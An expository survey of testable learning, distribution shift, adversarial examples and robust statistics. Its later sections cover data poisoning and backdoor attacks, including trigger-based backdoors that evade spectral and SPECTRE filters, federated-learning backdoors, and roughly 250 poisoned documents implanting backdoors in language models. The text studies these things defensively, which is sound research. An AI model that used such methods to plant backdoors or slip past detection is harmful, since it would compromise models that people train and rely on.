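A learner's error on fresh labelled examples doesn't settle whether the inputs satisfy its distributional assumption. In *Testing distributional assumptions of learning algorithms*, Rubinfeld and Vasilyan (2022) imagine a learner whose error should be within 0.01 of the lowest in its class if the inputs are Gaussian, but whose classifier gets 25% of fresh examples wrong. The inputs may be Gaussian and every function in the class may have an error of at least 24%, or the inputs may not be Gaussian and the learner may have missed a function with almost no error.

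Testing directly for a Gaussian distribution is impossible if closeness is measured in total variation distance. Suppose inputs are picked at random from a list of a trillion numbers drawn from a Gaussian. Their distribution is at distance 1 from the Gaussian, which gives probability zero to any finite list. But a sample of 10,000 inputs almost never contains a repeat, and without repeats it looks exactly like a Gaussian sample. For d independent coin flips a test exists, but it needs about 2^(d/2)/γ² examples, which is over 10¹⁵ when d = 100.

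Rubinfeld and Vasilyan therefore ask for less. In testable learning, the algorithm receives independent labelled examples from an unknown distribution and either rejects them or returns a classifier. Let opt be the lowest error of any function in the class on that distribution. The algorithm must meet two conditions with high probability:

- *Soundness*: if it accepts, its classifier has error at most opt + γ, whatever the distribution.
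- *Completeness*: if the inputs follow D, it accepts, whatever the labels.

The algorithm may accept inputs that are far from Gaussian, as long as learning still works on them.

### Matching moments

For halfspaces with Gaussian inputs, Rubinfeld and Vasilyan's test ignores the labels:

1. Reject if, in any coordinate, more than about a γ/(10d) share of the inputs lies beyond a large cut-off. Otherwise discard the inputs beyond it.
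2. Over the remaining inputs, average every product of coordinates up to some degree ℓ.
3. Compare each average with its Gaussian value. That value is zero if any coordinate has an odd power, and otherwise a product of factors 1, 3, 15 and so on for the powers 2, 4, 6.
4. Reject if any average is off by more than 1/(2d^ℓ). Otherwise accept, and run polynomial regression.

The first step is necessary because an arbitrary distribution may have infinite moments, which no sample can estimate.

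Their proof shows that if a distribution's moments are nearly Gaussian, it has light tails in every direction and no narrow band holds too much of its mass. Under those two conditions, some low-degree polynomial approximates each halfspace. *A Moment-Matching Approach to Testable Learning* (Gollakota, Klivans and Kothari, 2022) gives a more general argument based on sandwiching polynomials.

Let f be the best function in the class, and let p_down ≤ f ≤ p_up be its sandwiching polynomials, whose average difference under D is at most γ. This average is a weighted sum of the moments of D, where the weights are the coefficients of p_up − p_down. If every moment of the data is within s of its value under D, the average difference on the data is at most γ plus s times the sum of the absolute values of these coefficients. For small enough s, this is at most 2γ. Since f lies between the two polynomials,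 p_down is close to f on the data, and polynomial regression succeeds even if the data are not Gaussian.

For example, take d fair coin flips with values 1 and −1, and keep only the outcomes in which the product of the flips is 1. Any d−1 of the flips are still independent, so all moments of degree below d match those of ordinary coin flips, although half the possible inputs never occur. A moment test for coin flips accepts these data, and learning a halfspace from them works just as well.

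This argument reduces the running time for halfspaces from d^Õ(1/γ⁴) to d^Õ(1/γ²), which matches the best known time without a test. The result covers any function of a fixed number of halfspaces, for every target distribution that is anti-concentrated and has tails lighter than exponential. At γ = 0.1, the exponent is about 100, ignoring constants and logarithms.

Testing can account for most of the samples and queries when the learner may request labels for inputs of its own choosing. According to *Testing Distributions Against Bounded Distinguishers* (2026), such a learner needs poly(d/γ) samples and queries for halfspaces with Gaussian inputs, while the paper's testable version uses d^Õ(1/γ²).

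### Classes that are expensive to test

Rubinfeld and Vasilyan prove that there is no fast test for learning convex sets, whether based on moments or anything else, even though polynomial regression also learns this class under Gaussian inputs.

If the inputs are Gaussian and the labels are coin flips, the algorithm must accept, because completeness does not depend on the labels. In a second case, the inputs are picked at random from a list of Gaussian points, with the length of the list exponential in d. A random subset of the list is labeled 1 and all other points are labeled −1. In high dimensions, nearly every point on the list lies outside the convex hull of the others, so the convex hull of almost any subset contains none of the remaining points.

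A sample of moderate size looks the same as before, so the algorithm accepts again. This time a convex set fits essentially all the labels, so opt is close to zero, but the learner can only guess the labels of points it has not seen. Soundness therefore fails unless the sample is exponentially large. A similar argument works for monotone functions, because two random inputs are rarely comparable.

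| Class and target distribution | Running time without a test | Running time with a test |
|---|---|---|
| Halfspaces, Gaussian | d^Õ(1/γ²) | d^Õ(1/γ²) |
| Convex sets, Gaussian | d^Õ(√d/γ⁴) | at least 2^Ω(d) |
| Monotone functions, coin flips | 2^Õ(√d/γ²) | at least 2^Ω(d) |

Gollakota, Klivans and Kothari show that the number of examples needed for testable learning depends on the Rademacher complexity of the class, which measures how well functions in the class can fit random labels on a sample from D. The sample must be large enough that the functions fit random labels badly. For convex sets, this takes an exponentially large sample. An ordinary learner that can rely on Gaussian inputs does not need to meet this condition.

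### Accepting a whole family of distributions

A moment-matching test works for one target distribution at a time. With a Gaussian target, it rejects Laplace inputs, although halfspaces are easy to learn under both. *Tester-Learners for Halfspaces* (Gollakota, Klivans and colleagues, 2023) uses sum-of-squares certificates to accept a large family of distributions with a single test. Its algorithm learns halfspaces whose boundary passes through the origin, in time polynomial in d and 1/γ. The guarantee is weaker, with an error of a constant times opt, plus γ.

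The learner runs gradient descent on a smooth substitute for the number of mistakes and stops at some vector w perpendicular to the proposed boundary. The test then has to confirm that w points in nearly the same direction as the best such vector. This can go wrong if the inputs near the boundary hardly vary along some direction v, because they give almost no information about whether to tilt the boundary that way.

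The test therefore considers only the inputs in a narrow band around the boundary. For every unit vector v perpendicular to w, a constant share of these inputs must have |⟨v, x⟩| above some constant. By the Paley–Zygmund inequality, a moment bound is enough. If Z = ⟨v, x⟩², then

probability that Z exceeds half its average ≥ ¼ × (average of Z)² / (average of Z²).

For a Gaussian, the right-hand side is 1/12, or about 8%, while the true probability is 48%. The inequality is loose, but any positive constant is enough.

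The average of Z² is the fourth moment along v, so the test needs an upper bound on fourth moments relative to squared variances. This condition is called hypercontractivity, and a semidefinite program can search for a certificate of this bound. Hypercontractivity is a much weaker requirement than the anti-concentration used for clustering, which limits the mass in every narrow band.

Distributions that satisfy a Poincaré inequality have the required certificate, even after restriction to the band. The test accepts every such distribution that also meets mild conditions on its density. In 2023, the guarantee that it accepts all log-concave distributions with identity covariance depended on the Kannan–Lovász–Simonovits conjecture. Bizeul, Klartag and Lehec proved the conjecture in October 2026, so the guarantee now holds unconditionally. Diakonikolas and colleagues found certificates for sub-Gaussian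 distributions, but these do not extend the test to every sub-Gaussian input, because some such distributions have no mass near the origin.

The error improves to opt + γ under Massart noise, where the probability that a label is wrong may vary between inputs but stays below a fixed limit less than one half. *Testable Learning of General Halfspaces under Massart Noise* (2026) studies the same problem for boundaries that need not pass through the origin.

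### Tolerating small deviations

Moment matching also rejects distributions that almost satisfy the assumption. With d = 100 and ℓ = 4, the test allows each moment an error of 5 × 10⁻⁹. Moving the first coordinate to 5 in one input per million raises that coordinate's fourth moment by about 6 × 10⁻⁴, more than 100,000 times the allowed error.

A tolerant test must accept whenever the input distribution is within total variation distance τ of D, which raises the error bound to opt + τ + γ. *Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* gave the first efficient algorithms of this kind. In 2025, Klivans and colleagues obtained more general ones using iterative polynomial filtering, which they also used against corrupted inputs and labels. Their algorithm filters the data, rejects if the filter removed more than a τ + γ/2 fraction of the inputs, and otherwise runs polynomial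 regression on the rest.

If τ = 0.02 and γ = 0.04, the algorithm rejects when the filter removes more than 4% of the inputs. When the distribution is within 0.02 of D, all but about 2% of the inputs are equivalent to draws from D, by a coupling argument. Random fluctuations and the inliers lost in the filter's first step add at most another 1%. Beyond that, at most one in four removed inputs is an inlier. The filter therefore removes at most 3%/(1 − 1/4) = 4% of the inputs, and the algorithm accepts.

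Soundness does not require the distribution to be close to D. The classifier may be wrong on every removed input, which adds at most τ + γ/2 to its error. On the retained inputs, the filter keeps the average of p_up − p_down small, so regression comes close to the best function in the class.

This approach also gave the first testable learner with error opt + γ for log-concave inputs, a problem that had been open even for a single halfspace. The learner handles the class of all functions of k halfspaces under any fixed log-concave target distribution, including those with exponential tails. Earlier proofs compared moments one at a time, so they needed sandwiching polynomials with bounded coefficients. The filter controls the average of p_up − p_down directly, so the coefficients can be any size.

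The running time is polynomial in d for fixed k and γ, but the exponent grows at least as fast as e^(1/γ⁸). At γ = 0.1, ignoring constants, that is e to the power of 100 million. The 2023 algorithm is therefore far faster for log-concave inputs, if an error of a constant times opt is acceptable.

### Test inputs from another distribution

So far the classifier has faced new inputs from the same distribution as its training data. A hospital might instead train a classifier on its own patients and use it elsewhere. The learner then has labelled examples from the training distribution and unlabelled inputs from the test distribution. If the two can differ arbitrarily, no learner can guarantee accurate predictions on every test input. Two frameworks therefore let the learner decline to predict:

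- *Testable learning with distribution shift* (TDS): the learner either rejects the whole test set or returns a classifier with error at most γ on it. It must accept if the inputs have not shifted.
- *PQ learning*: the classifier may abstain on single inputs. On a test input, the probability that it answers and is wrong is at most γ. On an input from the training distribution, the probability that it abstains is also at most γ.

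If the training and test distributions are t apart in total variation distance, a PQ classifier abstains on at most a fraction t + γ of the test inputs. For example, if 5% of the test patients come from a population absent from the training data and γ = 0.01, it abstains on at most 6% of them. A TDS learner based on moment matching may reject the entire test set.

These guarantees assume that one function in the class labels both distributions correctly. Otherwise the achievable error depends on λ, the smallest combined error that any single function in the class has on the training and test data. Some dependence on λ is unavoidable because the learner sees no test labels. If the same symptoms indicate a different disease at the second hospital, the learner cannot detect this from the inputs alone.

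*Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* handles both problems by removing outliers from the test inputs. For a chosen α between 0 and 1, the filter guarantees that

- for every low-degree polynomial p, the retained test inputs contribute at most 200/α times the training average of p² to the test average of p²;
- the filter would remove at most an αt + γ/2 share of the training distribution.

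Suppose regression on the training data finds a polynomial p whose average squared distance from the true function f is small. The argument here also requires the sandwiching polynomials for f, p_down and p_up, to have a small average squared difference. Then p − p_down and p_up − p_down both have small mean squares on the training distribution. By the first guarantee, these mean squares stay small on the retained test inputs. Since |p − f| is at most |p − p_down| + (p_up − p_down), p still predicts f there.

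The second guarantee determines α. A PQ learner must handle any shift, including t = 1, so α must be about γ/2 to keep abstentions on the training distribution below γ. At γ = 0.1, the first factor is then 4,000. A tolerant TDS learner only has to accept shifts of order γ, so α can be a constant. This is consistent with the smaller exponents in the table's last column. The first row of the table applies only to Gaussian training inputs, the last row only to coin flips, and the other rows to either.

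| Class | PQ: abstain on single inputs | TDS: accept or reject the test set |
|---|---|---|
| Halfspaces, noiseless labels | d^O(log(1/γ)) | d^O(log(1/γ)) |
| Halfspaces, noisy labels | d^Õ(1/γ⁴) | d^Õ(1/γ²) |
| Intersections of k halfspaces, noisy labels | d^Õ(k⁶/γ⁴) | d^Õ(k⁶/γ²) |
| Decision trees of size s, noisy labels | d^O(log(s/γ)) | d^O(log(s/γ)) |

Earlier PQ algorithms did not use the training distribution. They relied on a subroutine for learning with noisy labels under arbitrary inputs, which takes time exponential in a power of d for halfspaces. For noiseless halfspaces, the new bound is about 40,000 steps at γ = 0.1 and d = 100, ignoring constants, while most running times for these classifiers are astronomical.

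### Test inputs moved slightly by an adversary

An adversary may also change each test input by a small amount, as with images that look unaltered to a person but fool a classifier. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, analysed this for a mixture of two Gaussians. The training data are clean. Each label y is 1 or −1 with equal probability, and the input is

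x = yθ + σg,

where g is standard Gaussian noise and θ is an unknown vector of length √d, so that its coordinates have typical size 1. The noise level σ is a small constant times d^(1/4). At test time, the adversary may change every coordinate by up to r.

One labelled example (x, y) is enough for ordinary accuracy. The classifier w = yx labels a new input x′ with the sign of ⟨w, x′⟩. Multiplied by the correct label, this score averages about d, because both w and x′ contain θ. Its standard deviation is about σ²√d, which is a small constant times d. With d = 10,000 and σ = 5, the average is 10,000 and the standard deviation about 2,550, so fewer than one input in a thousand gets the wrong label. The classifier is reliable because it combines all 10,000 coordinates, each of which is nearly useless alone because its noise is five times its signal.

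The adversary can exploit the noise in w. It moves each coordinate of the input by r against the sign of the matching coordinate of w, which lowers the score by r times the sum of the absolute values of w's coordinates. That sum is about 40,700 here because each coordinate of w is mostly noise. With r = 0.5, the score falls by about 20,300 and nearly every input gets the wrong label.

Averaging yx over n examples reduces the noise in w by a factor of √n and leaves θ unchanged. The table shows the effect for d = 10,000, σ = 5 and r = 0.5, with each coordinate of θ equal to 1 or −1.

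| Examples n | Average score before the attack | Loss to the adversary | Standard deviation | Error under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 20,300 | 2,550 | nearly 100% |
| 4 | 10,000 | 10,800 | 1,350 | about 70% |
| 9 | 10,000 | 7,800 | 970 | about 1% |
| 16 | 10,000 | 6,500 | 800 | below 0.01% |

While noise dominates w, the loss is about 0.8·rdσ/√n. It drops below the average score d once n exceeds a constant times r²σ², which is of order r²√d.

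No other learner does much better. To prove this, Schmidt and colleagues draw θ itself from a standard Gaussian. After n examples, everything the learner knows about θ is a Gaussian distribution centred at

z = n/(σ² + n) × (average of the yx).

From the learner's point of view, new inputs with label 1 therefore follow a Gaussian centred at z, and new inputs with label −1 follow a Gaussian with the same spread centred at −z. The adversary subtracts z from inputs with label 1 and adds z to inputs with label −1. Both then follow the same Gaussian centred at zero, so no classifier can do better than random guessing.

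The adversary can do this if no coordinate of z exceeds r. Each coordinate of z has standard deviation √(n/(σ² + n)), and the largest of the d coordinates is about √(2 log d) times that. The attack therefore works whenever n is below roughly r²σ²/(2 log d), which is of order r²√d/log d. The upper and lower bounds differ only by the logarithmic factor, but that factor matters at d = 10,000. With the numbers in the table, the lower bound is less than one example.

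The attack uses one fixed shift per class and works against every learning algorithm, including ones the adversary knows nothing about. Similarly, adversarial images made for one neural network often cause errors in others.

The gap depends on the shape of the distribution, and light tails do not prevent it. Schmidt and colleagues compare the Gaussian mixture with inputs whose coordinates are all 1 or −1, each slightly more likely to agree with yθ than not. Both distributions are sub-Gaussian, and for both, one example gives good ordinary accuracy but linear classifiers need about √d examples, up to logarithmic factors, to withstand an attack. For the ±1 inputs, however, rounding each coordinate to the nearer of 1 and −1 undoes any change smaller than 1, so a classifier that rounds first needs only one example to withstand such changes.

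Their 2018 experiments with neural networks are consistent with this. Rounding-like filters greatly reduced the data needed for robustness on MNIST, whose handwritten digits are nearly black and white, but made no significant difference on the colour photographs of CIFAR-10. A CIFAR-10 network trained against attacks classified 87% of ordinary test images correctly but only 47% of attacked ones, the best published result at the time. It had fitted the attacked training images almost perfectly, so the low accuracy on attacked test images was due to poor generalisation. On SVHN, a set of over 600,000 house-number images, ordinary accuracy levelled off with far fewer examples than robust accuracy did.

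The additional examples need not have labels. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data* (2019) proves that in the Gaussian mixture, one labelled example and enough unlabelled ones give an accurate and robust classifier. The variance of the inputs is d + σ² along θ and σ² in every perpendicular direction, or 10,025 against 25 in the example above. The top eigenvector of the unlabelled data's covariance therefore gives θ up to its sign, and the labelled example determines the sign. This method relies on the mixture model. In photographs, the direction of largest variance may reflect overall brightness rather than the difference between the classes.

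## Measured performance on real data and under attack

Real data rarely meet the conditions of the earlier theorems, and real samples are usually much smaller than the theorems require. An estimator can fail because the inliers violate the assumption, because the code omits a step that the proof relies on, or because the theorem bounds something other than the damage the attacker wants to do. The experiments below include failures of all three kinds and some successes that no theorem explains.

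### Synthetic Gaussians and a genetic map of Europe

The first tests of the filter used data that satisfied its assumptions. *Being Robust (in High Dimensions) Can Be Practical* drew inliers from a Gaussian with identity covariance in 100 to 400 dimensions, with 400,000 points in the 400-dimensional case, and made 10% of the data outliers. The filter had almost the same error as averaging the inliers alone, while the errors of the ordinary average, the geometric median and a rule that discards distant points grew with the dimension.

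In tests of estimating an unknown covariance in up to 100 dimensions with 5% outliers, the filter added about 10⁻⁴ to the error of the sample covariance of the clean data in the larger dimensions. Lai and colleagues' method added between 0.1 and 2. The filter achieved this accuracy in 100 dimensions with 20,000 points, although the theorem requires about four million.

These outliers were not the worst possible. At ε = 0.05, an optimal adversary forces an error of order 0.05 on every estimator, hundreds of times the error measured in the experiment. The code also departed from the theory because a direct implementation often removed no outliers. The final version adjusts its cut-off until it discards between ε/2 and 3ε/2 of the points, so the analyst needs a reasonably good estimate of ε.

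The test on real data used genetic measurements of 1,387 Europeans, reduced to 20 dimensions. An earlier study had found that plotting such data along its two directions of largest variance gave a rough map of Europe, with people from neighbouring countries close together. Adding a small share of artificial points destroyed the map. Discarding distant points did not restore it, but filtering restored most of it. The comparison was by eye because the true covariance is unknown. Diakonikolas and Kane describe this result and early results in machine-learning security as proof-of-concept improvements, which seems right.

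### More coordinates than points

Datasets often have about as many coordinates as data points, or more. *Robust High-Dimensional Mean Estimation With Low Data Size, an Empirical Study* (Anderson and Phillips, 2025) compares mean estimators in this setting. The table gives their errors for 500 points in 500 dimensions, with Gaussian inliers and 10% outliers. The ordinary average had an error of 2.47, while the average of the inliers alone would have one of about 1.05. The quantum entropy filter scores points along many directions at once, giving more weight to directions with more variance.

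| Method | Error with original threshold | Error with adjusted threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Filter along the top eigenvector | 13.5 | 1.07 |
| Quantum entropy filter | 20.8 | 1.04 |
| Semidefinite program | 1.62 | 1.17 |

The original filters stop when the largest variance in any direction falls below 1.69. But with as many coordinates as points, chance alone pushes the largest variance of a clean Gaussian sample to about (1+√(d/n))² = 4, so the filters kept deleting points until almost none remained. They failed even though the inliers were exactly Gaussian, because the threshold requires on the order of d/ε² points, or 50,000 here. Anderson and Phillips replaced the threshold with (1+√(d/n)+10/√n)², about 6.0 here, and the filters then nearly matched the average of the inliers. Both adjusted filters ran in under a second, while the semidefinite program took nearly 20 minutes.

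The exact shape of the inliers' distribution mattered much less. With Laplace or Poisson coordinates, the adjusted filters did almost as well as with Gaussian ones. With a heavy-tailed Student's t distribution, they beat even the average of the inliers, as the theory of heavy tails suggests.

### Embeddings from language and image models

Known covariance was the assumption that did matter on real data. Language models represent each use of a word as a vector, called an embedding. Anderson and Phillips took embeddings of the word "field" from four models, with 384 to 768 coordinates. The inliers came from sentences about fields of land. The outliers, which made up 0 to 45% of the 400 points, came from sentences about fields of study.

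Both filters assume identity covariance. Anderson and Phillips could only divide the data by a single number to make the variance average 1 across directions, which leaves differences between directions in place. The filter along the top eigenvector did much worse than the ordinary average, even without outliers, apparently because it treated the natural variation of the embeddings as corruption. On image embeddings, with cats as inliers and dogs as outliers, it still failed to beat the ordinary average even when there were far more points than coordinates.

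The quantum entropy filter came close to the average of the inliers for all four language models when a rule stopped it after it had removed a 2ε fraction of the points, but it did badly without that rule. No theorem justifies the rule, but it limits how much harm a false assumption can do. The median of means, a much simpler method, also clearly beat the ordinary average on the language-model embeddings.

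### Poisoned text classifiers

Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, studied attackers who choose outliers to defeat a particular defence, which nobody did in the tests above. They trained linear classifiers to detect spam in the Enron emails and to tell positive from negative IMDB film reviews. Before training, the defender used one of five common detectors to discard the most anomalous 5% of each class. One detector, for instance, measured each example's distance from the centre of its class, and another measured its distance from its nearest neighbours.

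Koh and colleagues raised the error from 3% to 24% on Enron and from 12% to 29% on IMDB by adding 3% poisoned examples, whichever detector the defender used. They coordinated the poisoned examples so that each looked ordinary to the detectors. They assumed the attacker knew the clean training data, the test data and the training procedure. Most of the attacks still worked when the defender changed the training procedure without the attacker's knowledge, but a detector based on training loss then reduced the damage considerably.

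None of the five detectors has a guarantee against coordinated outliers, so these results contradict no theorem. Koh and colleagues also blame the training objective. A linear classifier usually minimises a loss that grows without limit as an example moves further onto the wrong side of the boundary, so a few examples can have a large influence. Minimising the number of mistakes would limit that influence but is computationally hard.

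*Sever* (Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues, 2018) applies the filter to this problem. The algorithm trains a model and computes the gradient of each example's loss, which measures how that example would change the model's parameters. It then removes examples whose gradients are extreme along the direction of largest variance, and retrains. If the clean examples' gradients have bounded covariance at every setting of the parameters, their average at the final model is at most of order √ε. For a convex loss, the model is then close to the best one.

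They tested Sever on two real datasets:

- *Drug activity.* The task was to predict how strongly molecules act on a protein, from 3,084 training examples with 410 features. With 10% outliers, Sever's mean squared error was 1.42, compared with 1.51 to 2.33 for other defences and 1.23 without outliers. Most of the other defences did worse than removing nothing, because they mainly deleted inliers.
- *Enron spam.* The training set had 4,137 emails with 5,116 features, and the attacks came from Koh and colleagues' method. With 1% outliers, Sever's error was at most 7.3%, compared with 13.4% to 20.5% for other defences. With 3% outliers, it rose to 13.5%.

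Six of the 48 attacks were unusually effective, and one of them produced the 13.5% error. The model classified some of the outliers correctly, so their gradients were zero and Sever could not detect them until it had removed other outliers. Sever's proof assumes that the filter runs until the variance of the gradients is small, but the experiments ran it for exactly two rounds. A third round reduced the error under all six attacks to at most 7.4%, so the most likely cause of the higher errors is that the experiments did not use the proof's stopping rule.

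The theory doesn't explain Sever's success on Enron either. For this kind of classifier, the theorem requires about d/ε emails, or 500,000 at ε = 0.01. It also assumes that few inputs lie near any one hyperplane, but nearly every email lies on the hyperplane where a given rare word has count zero. Even if these conditions held, the theorem would bound the excess loss only by order ε^(1/4), which is 0.32. The attacks were also a weaker test than they might have been, because their designers had aimed them at other defences and Diakonikolas and colleagues then picked the ones that hurt Sever most. Koh and colleagues proposed attacking Sever directly as future work.

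### Backdoors and robust covariance

Koh and colleagues' attacker wanted to raise the error on ordinary test data. A backdoor attacker instead makes the model misclassify only inputs that contain a chosen trigger, such as a small mark on an image, so accuracy on ordinary data stays intact.

*Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (2018) proposed a test based on the filter. The defender trains a neural network on the suspect data, takes the network's internal representation of each example in a class, removes the examples that are extreme along the top eigenvector, and retrains. The test works if some cut-off along that eigenvector has less than an ε fraction of the clean examples beyond it and less than an ε fraction of the poisoned examples within it.

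In *SPECTRE*, Hayase, Kong and colleagues (2021) showed that this condition often fails. They poisoned CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs with 5,000 clean training images per class, so that a model trained on it would classify trucks carrying a trigger as deer. The table gives the attack's success rate on triggered test images.

| Poisoned images (share of clean images in the class) | No defence | Spectral signatures | SPECTRE |
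|---|---|---|---|
| 500 (10%) | 94% | 0.4% | 0% |
| 250 (5%) | 89% | 88% | 0.1% |
| 125 (2.5%) | 63% | 83% | 0% |

With 125 poisoned images, the spectral-signature defence made the attack more successful, because it removed clean images and left the poisoned ones. The representations of clean images vary far more in some directions than in the one that separates them from the poisoned images, so the top eigenvector does not align with the separating direction. The same problem limits the filter for means when the covariance is unknown.

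SPECTRE robustly estimates the covariance of the clean representations and rescales the data so that the clean variance is the same in every direction. The poisoned images then stand out enough to be identified by their quantum entropy scores. In the test with 125 poisoned images, SPECTRE found 124, compared with 51 when the data were rescaled with the ordinary covariance and none when they were not rescaled. SPECTRE also removed every poisoned image in nine tests where the attacker gave the poisoned images plausible labels.

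The covariance guarantee behind SPECTRE assumes that the representations are Gaussian and requires about d²/ε² of them. With d = 4,096 coordinates and ε = 0.05, that is about 6.7 billion, but each class has only 5,000 images. Hayase and colleagues therefore keep only the leading directions, at most about 100, and choose the number automatically. Even 20 directions would require 160,000 images. If they keep too many, the clean data become heavy-tailed in some directions and detection can collapse. As with Sever, the method worked well on data that did not meet its theorem's conditions, but that does not guarantee it will work against the next attack.

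Later attacks got past these defences. *Backdoor Attacks Against Dataset Distillation* (2023) planted a backdoor in distilled data, a small synthetic dataset that stands in for a large real one, and found SPECTRE unreliable across the datasets tested. A distilled dataset probably contains too few examples to estimate a covariance.

*Input-Aware Dynamic Backdoor Attack Against Quantum Neural Networks* (2026) tested a trigger that changes with each input. On MNIST digits, the attack's spectral outlier score was 0.101, below the 0.122 of a clean reference sample, while three older attacks scored between 0.168 and 0.288. The spectral test assumes that poisoned examples share a direction, and these apparently did not. This is narrow evidence, but the spectral test's weakness does not seem specific to quantum neural networks or handwritten digits.

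### Federated learning

In federated learning, many clients train a shared model on their own data and send only their updates to a server. The server can treat each client's gradient as a data point and average the gradients robustly. Robust averaging works well when the model has few parameters. In simulations, Zhang and Singer's 2026 reweighting method estimated average gradients almost as accurately as an oracle.

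A neural network has far more parameters than the server has clients. Suppose 100 clients send gradients with a million coordinates and, optimistically, that honest gradients are Gaussian with identity covariance. By the formula above, the largest variance in any direction is then about 10,200 even without an attack. An attacker who controls 10 clients can raise the variance along one chosen direction from 1 to about 100 before this maximum noticeably changes. That shifts the average by 3.3 standard deviations in that direction, where sampling error is only 0.1. The shift could be enough to plant a backdoor, but it would be negligible in a bound on the total distance, because the sampling error over all million coordinates adds up to 100.

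Honest clients also differ from one another. A hospital that treats a rare disease sends unusual gradients, so the honest gradients have a large variance in some directions, and the error bound grows with that variance. If the server assumes a small variance, the filter removes the hospital's gradients.

*Towards a Defense Against Federated Backdoor Attacks Under Continuous Training* (2022), also titled *Towards a Defense against Backdoor Attacks in Continual Federated Learning*, proposes training two models instead of relying on a single robust average. The main model learns continually from all clients. The second starts afresh each round, trains only on clients that pass a filter such as SPECTRE, and stops early, before it can learn a backdoor from any attackers the filter missed. The paper proves that this prevents backdoors in a simplified setting when SPECTRE is the filter.

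It also proves that the robust covariance is essential. If the attacker places all poisoned representations together in a direction where clean ones vary little, a filter without rescaling removes only clean ones. Rescaling with the ordinary covariance also fails, because it makes the total variance equal in every direction, so the filter can't single out the poisoned one.

### Backdoors from a few hundred documents

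In 2025, researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute found that about 250 poisoned documents could implant a backdoor in language models of several sizes, even though the larger models were trained on far more clean data. Guarantees in terms of ε improve as clean data are added, but this attack was hardly weaker against the larger models.

Suppose 250 of the 100 million documents in a training set are poisoned, so that ε is 2.5 in a million. Assuming only bounded covariance, the error in the mean is of order √ε, or 0.0016 standard deviations. A filter can estimate the mean this accurately without removing a single poisoned document, because the 250 documents would have to lie 200 standard deviations from the rest to raise the variance in some direction by even 10%.

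The guarantees for classifiers have the same gap. They bound the error on inputs from the clean distribution, where the trigger almost never occurs. A model can therefore misclassify every triggered input and still satisfy the bound, even when the assumptions hold and the algorithm is exact. As with the rare mutation in regression, the clean data contain almost no information about how the model should treat the trigger. A defence has to find the poisoned documents or test the model's behaviour on possible triggers.

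### Real groups that look like outliers

In the genetic experiment, the filter also removed some of the real people, particularly those from Eastern Europe and Turkey. The dataset contained only four people from Turkey, or 0.3% of the total. The paper considers it reasonable for any robust algorithm to treat them as outliers, and I agree when the goal is to estimate the covariance of the whole population. If an adversary may control 1% of the data, no algorithm can tell from the measurements alone whether four unusual people are real or planted. Removing four people who are 10 standard deviations from the population's mean moves that mean by only 0.03 standard deviations. But their removal matters to anyone who uses the map to study Turkey, or who trains a medical classifier that will serve Turkish patients.

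Filters may also remove much larger groups of inliers when their assumption about variance is wrong. Anderson and Phillips tested inliers from three equally common Gaussian clusters, with centres about 22 standard deviations apart in 500 dimensions. Several methods, including the filter along the top eigenvector, got much worse as contamination increased, possibly because they removed an entire cluster. The variance along the line through the centres is about 334, while the filter is designed for roughly equal variance in every direction. Allowing for a variance of 334 would protect all three clusters, but the error bound would be about 18 times larger than for a variance of 1.

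On the Enron data, Sever removes enough examples from each class to handle an attacker who puts every outlier in the smaller one. If that class made up a quarter of the data and ε were 3%, Sever would remove about 12% of each class, and all the removed examples would be legitimate if there were no attack.

The genetic paper showed the loss by plotting the points left after filtering by country, which any analyst with group labels can do. Filtering each group separately would avoid judging everyone by the majority's distribution, but it would leave small groups open to attack. An adversary who controls 1% of 1,387 records has about 14 points, which could outnumber the four real people from Turkey.
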